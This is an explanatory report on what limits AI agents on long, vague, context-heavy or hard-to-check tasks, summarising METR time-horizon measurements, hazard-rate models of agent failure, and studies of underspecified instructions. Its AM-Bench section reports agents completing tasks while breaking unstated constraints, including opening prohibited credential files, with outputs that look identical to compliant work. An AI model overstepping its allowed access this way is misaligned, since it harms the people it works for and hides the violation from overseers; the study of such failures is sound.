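# Limits to AI automation of long, high-context tasks, and the human bottlenecks that remain

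## Four things that make a task hard to hand to an AI

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. The model proposes an action, a program called the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes its next action. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal this way without a person doing each one.

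AI agents now finish some software tasks that take skilled people several days. They do worse when the instructions are vague, when the work depends on knowledge nobody wrote down, or when nobody can quickly tell whether the result is right. Forecasts of how fast AI will take over skilled work depend on how long these weaknesses last. They also depend on how quickly people can direct, review and authorise what agents do, which may limit progress once agents do most of the other work.

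In everyday talk, "hard" and "complex" conflate four properties of a task: how long it is, how well it is specified, how much context it needs and how easily the result can be checked. Each can change without the others changing, as a single small job can show.

### One billing bug, made harder in four ways

Suppose a company's invoicing program overcharges customers who change their subscription mid-month. An engineer is given the faulty function, the correct rule for splitting the fee, instructions to change no other file, and two hundred old invoices with the right totals. A test program compares the function's output with those totals in under a minute. A competent programmer who has never worked for the company would need about an hour to fix the function.

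Length is the time a task takes a skilled person. Suppose the same faulty rule runs through sixty functions that feed one another, so that each repair changes the numbers the next function receives. The rule, the limits and the test invoices are as clear as before, but the job now takes a week. It is one long task only because the functions interact, not because there are sixty of them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out.

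Specification is the degree to which the instructions define what counts as success and which limits apply. If the request for the earlier one-hour fix is only "stop the billing complaints", correcting the function would reduce complaints, but so would refunding everyone who overpaid or making the disputed line harder to find on the invoice. All three are quick to do, and quick to test once somebody has chosen one. But nobody in the company has decided about refunds, so a veteran of the billing team knows no more about the right answer than a stranger does.

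Context is the knowledge of the project, the organisation or its people that a task needs but its instructions leave out. Somebody already has this knowledge. Suppose again that the goal, the limits and the test invoices are clear, but the function relies on price codes that the billing team invented years ago and never documented. A team member who knows the codes finishes in an hour, while an equally able newcomer spends two days working them out from old records. A high-context task is one that an insider can finish much faster than an equally able newcomer because of this kind of knowledge.

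A task is checkable if someone can test its result quickly, cheaply and correctly, often with a program. The overcharge would be hard to check if it happened only when two servers handled the same payment at the same instant, about once every few months, and nobody could reproduce it on demand. Even with an exact instruction (no customer may pay twice), well-documented code and a repair that takes an hour to write, it might not be known until next year whether the repair worked. Other results are hard to test because their quality is a matter of judgment, such as whether later engineers will find a chosen design easy to maintain. A task is a judgment task if quality matters and there is no clear, fast test of it.

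In real jobs these properties tend to occur together. A project to replace the whole billing system is long, starts from a vague request, runs into old customs that nobody wrote down, and can be judged only after a year of invoices. Tasks that combine several of these properties are usually called "messy". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated tasks on 16 messiness factors, including scarce resources, novelty and conditions that change during the work. They found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. The label is useful, but it doesn't identify which property caused a failure. Any one of them could make an agent fail at the billing project, and a remedy for one, such as a longer briefing, may not help with another.

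### How METR measures length

Most forecasts about long tasks measure length with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and their co-authors at METR introduced. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which researchers test models, each cover a narrow band of difficulty, and models soon solve nearly everything in them. Researchers therefore couldn't use them to place a model from 2019 and one from 2025 on a single scale.

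David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, gave another reason in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. By then, models could answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can solve, but they still failed at modest practical tasks. A scale that rates problems by how few people can solve them misses that weakness. METR instead times people who already have the relevant expertise. This removes expertise from the measure and leaves something closer to the number of actions a task requires, although Rein called that idea "mushy" and hard to put into practice.

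METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. Its 2025 collection held 170 tasks, from single steps of about a second to projects of 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to infer from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a thirtyfold gain as the target. METR hired baseliners, skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gave them the same instructions as the AI agents. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating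 the figure. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scored the attempts. For tasks scored on a scale, METR set the pass mark at human performance, so every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

For each agent METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale the step from ten minutes to twenty is as large as the step from ten hours to twenty. The formula is

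$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and the fit finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's record. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, $\beta(\log h - \log t)$ must equal $\log 4$, which gives the 80% time horizon that METR (2026) states in a post on its modelling assumptions:

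$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, its curve has a slope of about 0.86, and its predicted success rate is 80% on 24-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks.

### What a two-hour horizon means

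A model with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

An AI agent that succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks may do some of them reliably and consistently fail at others. METR looked at how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average may therefore be a poor guide to whether to delegate a particular job, because knowing how long the job takes a person isn't enough to tell which third it belongs to.

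The two hours is also how long the work takes a newcomer. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelance contractors, because they start each task with little or no background. An experienced member of a team might do equivalent work much faster. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore manage only jobs that an insider finishes in less than half an hour.

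The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at a similar exponential pace, though the horizons themselves differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### The trend and the latest figures

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

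Later measurements show faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten each year, compared with a little over three for a seven-month doubling.

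Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. When METR switched to the larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though both estimates used mostly the same models.

The table lists selected 50% horizons, with 95% confidence intervals where METR supplied them. The interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, a METR researcher, had expected the best model to reach a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

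| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9 minutes) | METR, January 2026 |
| o3 | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4 hours) | METR, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours (2 to 8 hours) | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12 hours) | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | METR and Cotra, March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Faisal, November 2026 |

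The intervals widen towards the bottom because the old collection was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that collection. The November tasks extend the range, but most of their human times are estimates, as Faisal notes. In its March post METR reckoned that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. Even in the January collection, people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

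A model's fitted time horizon can fall when its results improve. As an experiment, METR replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the fitted 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to fit those failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs almost linearly elsewhere. Progress from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than progress from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

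The growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, because the recorded times would then understate how hard those tasks are. On this evidence, "a working week" is a fair sign that the best models have moved from tasks that take people hours to tasks that take days, but it is too rough to support finer comparisons.

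All of this concerns length. METR built the tasks behind the original trend to be self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can score, partly to make the comparison fair to both agents and baseliners. Rein added practical reasons for staying with software: METR's main worries about AI risk involve it, developers concentrate their efforts there, and a program can verify code far more easily than it can judge fiction. The design holds specification, context and checkability near their easiest settings while length varies. Researchers can use it to compare the one-hour billing fix with the sixty-function version, but it gives almost no information about the vague request, the undocumented price codes or the fault that appears twice a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November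 update included some judgment tasks and that models remained weaker on them than on coding. To learn how much each of the other three properties lowers an agent's performance, researchers have to vary it separately.

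## Why longer tasks fail more often

A long task is often two shorter ones in a row, and an agent has to get both right. If it succeeds at half of its eight-hour tasks, it has only a one-in-four chance of completing a sixteen-hour task made up of two such tasks, assuming they are equally risky and independent. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used this reasoning to build a simple model of task length and reliability in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The model assumes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need, not those the agent takes.

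### A constant chance of failure per minute

Statisticians who study how long things last before they fail call this risk the hazard rate. If it is $\lambda$ per minute, the agent gets through one minute with a probability of about $1-\lambda$, and through $t$ minutes with a probability of about $(1-\lambda)^t$. For small $\lambda$ that is very nearly $e^{-\lambda t}$. In terms of the 50% time horizon $T_{50}$, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

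$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

Radioactive atoms follow the same law, and $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Setting $S(t)$ equal to any required success rate $p$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at that rate:

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about 0.015 times as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. Ord estimated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every 3.6 months, the lag is just under two years.

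The model would hold if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. How finely the task is divided doesn't matter, since an hour's work carries the same risk as six ten-minute pieces together. Ord also inferred that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, because an agent that could repair them would sometimes fail a subtask and still complete the task.

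Ord's curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well overall as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports a similar tie on a public collection of mathematical programming problems, where the two kinds of curve ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Curves that agree near the 50% mark can still differ widely at the ends, so the 80% horizon is a better test of which fits.

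### Where the model misses

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard much worse. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, gives METR's first figures for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one.

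Some of that gap may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) very tentatively suggests raising 80% horizons by about 20%. Newer models such as Opus 4.6 provide even weaker evidence because METR had so few long tasks to measure them with.

The evidence across many models is stronger. Hamilton (2026) doubted that a two-day task is just a longer version of a two-hour one, and fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

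$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, this reduces to Ord's model, in which the hazard is constant. The hazard falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard. He noted that $k$ had hardly changed between older and newer models, and that the newer ones had improved because their hazard was lower throughout the task.

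The table applies the formula to a 50% horizon of five hours.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Typical agent ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 minutes | 16 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 45 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 20% | 12 hours | 20 hours | 49 hours |

Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than a constant hazard would predict. The top row is unreliable, because METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull yet gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99%, a level much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

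### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A falling hazard could arise simply because some tasks are easier per minute than others, as a footnote in Ord's 2025 paper explains. It could also mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then or has started to run tests and repair its own mistakes. Ord suggested repair as one reason why people's success falls off more slowly than a constant hazard predicts.

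Suppose that at every length half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and that the hazard is constant within each task. The agent then succeeds on 50% of three-hour tasks. On sixteen-hour tasks it fails nearly all the hard ones but completes half of the easy ones, so it succeeds on 25% overall, where a single half-life of three hours would predict 2.5%. The 80% horizon is 40 minutes, compared with 58 minutes under the single half-life. These are the deviations that Hamilton found, and here they occur without the hazard falling during any task.

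In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that success curves alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces METR's fitted curve exactly. Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty. A Weibull fit to the results gave a $k$ of 0.53, close to Hamilton's estimates for real agents.

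Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. A commenter on METR's LessWrong announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, reported that the model solved a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but about half of those that take four to sixteen. According to Zhao's summary, Moss (2026) found that the 80% horizon changes about tenfold depending on whether the curve describes a task of typical difficulty or an average over easy and hard tasks.

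In their re-analysis of October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian estimated a separate difficulty for each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. They found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should drop from 95% success to 50% over that range. Curves with the flat stretch predicted results on held-out tasks better than a METR-style curve did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which are now old. Their warning about longer tasks matters more for current models. They caution that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising steadily with human time beyond the present collection, and that there may be another flat or unusually steep stretch.

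### Repeated tries at the same task

Running an agent several times on the same task gives information that a single success curve lacks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if task length alone determined an agent's chance of success and the runs were independent, the agent would succeed every time or fail every time in about 60% of METR's sets of repeated runs. The actual share was 83%, which is consistent with GPT-5's record of always solving some two-hour tasks and never solving others.

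Repeated runs can also test for a constant hazard when tasks vary in difficulty. If a task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, one run succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ and four runs all succeed with probability $e^{-4\lambda t}$, which is also the chance of one success on a task four times as long with the same hazard. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so if the mix of the two is the same at every length, the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Merlet Echavarría (2026), as relayed by Zhao, found it to be only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on METR's data, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 1.6 within each task in the Weibull formula. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao also discusses, reports values above 1 as well. On this reading, the hazard rises as a task goes on, and the falling hazard that persuaded Ord comes from mixing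 easy tasks with hard ones.

Models are also inconsistent for reasons other than task length. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several developers got that question wrong. The benchmark tests whether a model answers correctly every time it is asked, and whether it still does so when the question is varied. If a model sometimes fails tasks that take seconds, some of its failures are not caused by length, and its success rate will stay below 100% however short the task.

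### Errors per step, and errors that follow errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, counted steps instead of minutes. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% it can complete 693 with the same odds, and at 99.99% about 6,900. Each improvement makes the feasible task ten times longer but would raise the score on a benchmark of one-step questions by less than one percentage point, so the benchmark might look saturated. Correcting mistakes has the same effect as avoiding them. An agent that errs on one step in a hundred but corrects nine out of ten errors makes a fatal error once in a thousand steps.

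To test whether accuracy per step stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them (Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba) had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

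Accuracy could fall over a long task because a longer record is harder to work with, or because the record contains the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, though models with more than 200 billion parameters came close to perfect. The more errors the researchers planted, the further accuracy fell, and larger models were not protected from this effect. Sinha and colleagues call it self-conditioning, and tentatively suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

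Earlier errors have little effect on models trained to reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all right or all wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Even the large DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without it. Among models using reasoning, GPT-5 could do 2,176 at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would make one error in roughly 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540, a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step.

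Sinha and colleagues consider success at these sums necessary but far from sufficient for long real tasks. Their scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake, and real agents choose among many possible actions. But they also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including one that simulates online shopping.

Zhao's experiments, from November 2026, suggest that reasoning does not remove every harmful effect of length, at least in small models. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, 100 chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, doubling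 the chain from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer list of numbers in the prompt was the main cause of the drop for Qwen3-8B, and asking for more answers made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer list explained about half of the drop.

So a step that a model can do may become harder because it sits inside a longer task. Errors also became more frequent later in the chains. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs that completed all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant failure rate per step would predict from the first 24. Both findings complicate the evidence from repeated runs on METR's tasks. A $k$ of 1.6 describes what happens within a task only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the equivalent assumption failed in Zhao's chains. Nobody can check this assumption in METR's data,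 because they don't include the same task at two lengths. A steep success curve could mean that agents go wrong more often in the later hours of a long task, or that long tasks are harder from the first minute.

### Office tasks on which length matters little

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming and arithmetic, where one wrong step usually spoils the result. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that task length had a much weaker effect across a wider range of jobs. The researchers, at MIT FutureTech, started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each example in writing.

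People with experience of the job gave more than 60,000 ratings. They estimated how long each task takes a person, usually between one and ten hours, and scored each model's answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would receive it. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's work, and a 9 meant it was better than that. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

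Mertens and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in task duration lowered the share of minimally sufficient answers by only about 6.6 percentage points. For the best models of mid-2024, the fitted share was 67% on tasks of about six minutes and 44% on tasks of about five days. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, a share of 67% at six minutes would fall to 2% at one hour. Mertens and colleagues detected no decline with duration in roughly half of the 22 job families, including law and healthcare. The overall estimate changed little from the first version of the study, which used about 17,000 ratings and put the drop at 7.6 points. Estimates for individual job families changed more, and the steepest decline, for personal care and service, shrank by more than half with the larger sample.

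Newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to more than 70%. Mertens and colleagues project that if that pace continued, the success rate on most of these tasks would be 88% to 97% by 2030. Because success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, choosing shorter tasks improves reliability very little. Even at the end of the period, the best models reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

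On the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data, a tenfold increase in task length lowers a 60% success rate by about 26 percentage points, four times the drop in their own data. METR's shortest tasks explain little of the difference, since leaving them out made its slope only slightly flatter. Errors in the raters' estimates of duration would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to hide a slope as steep as METR's. Pooling 41 models didn't produce the flatter slope either, since most of the models had flat curves individually. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work is the likelier explanation.

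Their tasks were text only. The prompt supplied all the necessary information, and the model replied once, in no more than 700 words, without opening files or operating software. A briefing that takes a person two days of reading and drafting may be barely more work for a model than one that takes two hours. Human time then grows while the number of steps that depend on one another barely changes, and those steps drive the decline in Ord's model and in Sinha's formula. Mertens and colleagues similarly interpret the slope as reflecting the number of dependent steps. Errors also tend to do less damage in written work than in code, because a memo with one weak paragraph is still usable, while a program with one bad line may fail every test.

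"Minimally sufficient" is a lenient standard that raises success rates at every task length, but it does not explain why they fall so little as tasks get longer. The slope was about the same at the average-worker standard and slightly flatter at the superior one. Human judgment may explain some of the flatness. A rater who reads an answer without testing it will miss some errors at any standard, and an answer that stands in for days of work has more room for such errors. Disagreement among raters would also blur the difference between short and long tasks, though Mertens and colleagues doubt that this noise biases their results much. A fair guess is that the true decline is steeper than 6.6 points but much less steep than METR's. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, Mertens warned against equating these success rates with the share of tasks that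 firms could automate today, partly because AI seldom gets all the information it needs for a task in the workplace.

In actual use, too, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied how people used Claude in November 2025. Their sample, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, was one million conversations in the Claude.ai app and one million transcripts from the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. Claude itself read each transcript and answered set questions about it, including how well the work had gone. Anthropic estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours on Claude.ai, compared with two hours on METR's tasks.

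These numbers are less reliable than METR's, because no program tested the results and users tend to bring tasks they expect the model to manage. The gap between 3.5 hours on the API and 19 on Claude.ai is still informative. API use is mostly automated, whereas in 52% of the Claude.ai conversations people worked with the model, refining its output or learning from it as they went. A user who spots a mistake halfway through can keep it from spoiling later steps, so the user and model together can finish a longer task even though the model itself is no more reliable.

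## What happens when the instructions leave things out

A task is well-specified if its instructions make clear which results, and which ways of reaching them, are acceptable wherever the difference matters to the person asking. It is underspecified if they leave some of this unclear. For example, "stop the billing complaints" leaves unclear whether the agent may issue refunds. Two careful readers of such an instruction could disagree about whether the agent did the job, or whether it broke a rule along the way.

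### Four kinds of gap, and why they are normal

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at what was missing when agents failed at office tasks and found four kinds of gap. "Write the summary" lacks a goal because it doesn't say who the summary is for or how long it should be. "Book a reasonable flight" lacks a constraint if nobody has named a budget. "Run the analysis on the customer table" lacks an input if the company has several databases. "Send the report to the team" lacks background because the agent must already know which team that is and whether it uses email or chat. Some background is known only to insiders, which raises separate problems. In the experiments below, the requester knows the missing information but has left it out.

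Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation, and hardly anyone writes one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons. People can't foresee every situation, and thinking through the ones they can foresee often isn't worth the effort. Some terms are impossible to describe precisely, and others are impossible for a court to verify. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. The paper is about reward functions, the scoring rules that designers use to train an AI system, but the reasons apply equally to a written request.

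Incomplete contracts still work because people fill the gaps from shared norms. Suppose a mover's contract pays for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the mover walks around it because a court, an employer or a neighbour would blame them for knocking it over. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

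Today's agents run on models trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they have picked up many norms the robot lacked. But norms don't settle every case. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong if the patients who need it consider the vase sacred. When neither the instructions nor the norms determine what to do, an agent can guess, ask or stop.

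### Missing goals stop the work, missing constraints don't

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents do when instructions are ambiguous or incomplete. It used seven versions of each of 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and summarising access logs. One version had complete instructions. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (inputs and background) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models (DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each.

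A program scored a run as successful if it was both complete and compliant. A run was complete if it produced the required output through the required steps, and compliant if the log showed no forbidden action. The program applied the original task's rules to all seven versions, including rules the agent had never seen. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so stopping to ask generally left a run incomplete.

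| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

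With complete instructions, agents completed 77.0% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%. When the goal was unclear, they mostly failed to finish, but only 5.6% of the completed runs violated the intended constraints. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished almost as often as with complete instructions, but 77.5% of the completed runs violated the intended constraints. That share was 8.0% when the context was unclear. When the context was ambiguous, agents also processed about 69% more text than with complete instructions, probably because they searched for possible sources and compared them.

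A broken rule can be harder to notice than an unfinished job, because the finished work may look exactly like work that followed the rules. DeepSeek-V4 Pro produced the same access-log report, byte for byte, in all 12 runs that Huang and colleagues compared, even though in five of them it had opened material that the original task prohibited.

The zero in the bottom row is partly a result of the design. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete instructions banned the use of protected profiles, and the description of one tool warned that it exposed credentials. The version with missing constraints dropped the ban and the warning, and told the agent to use any validation material that appeared useful. A new employee might well have opened the file too. The result shows how rarely agents suspect a rule that nobody has mentioned, not whether they are willing to break rules they know. The version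 with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because it kept a ban on clearly secret material, and fewer than half of those runs complied. The missing-goal versions were also severe, and one named a file and listed several prohibitions but contained no request.

Agents asked a question in about a third of runs with a missing goal and in one in twenty with missing constraints. An agent can work on a task without knowing its constraints, but it needs a goal to aim at. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues gave each run that contained a question the average score of the same agent with complete instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals but only from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. These estimates are generous because they assume a full answer and ignore any damage done before the question.

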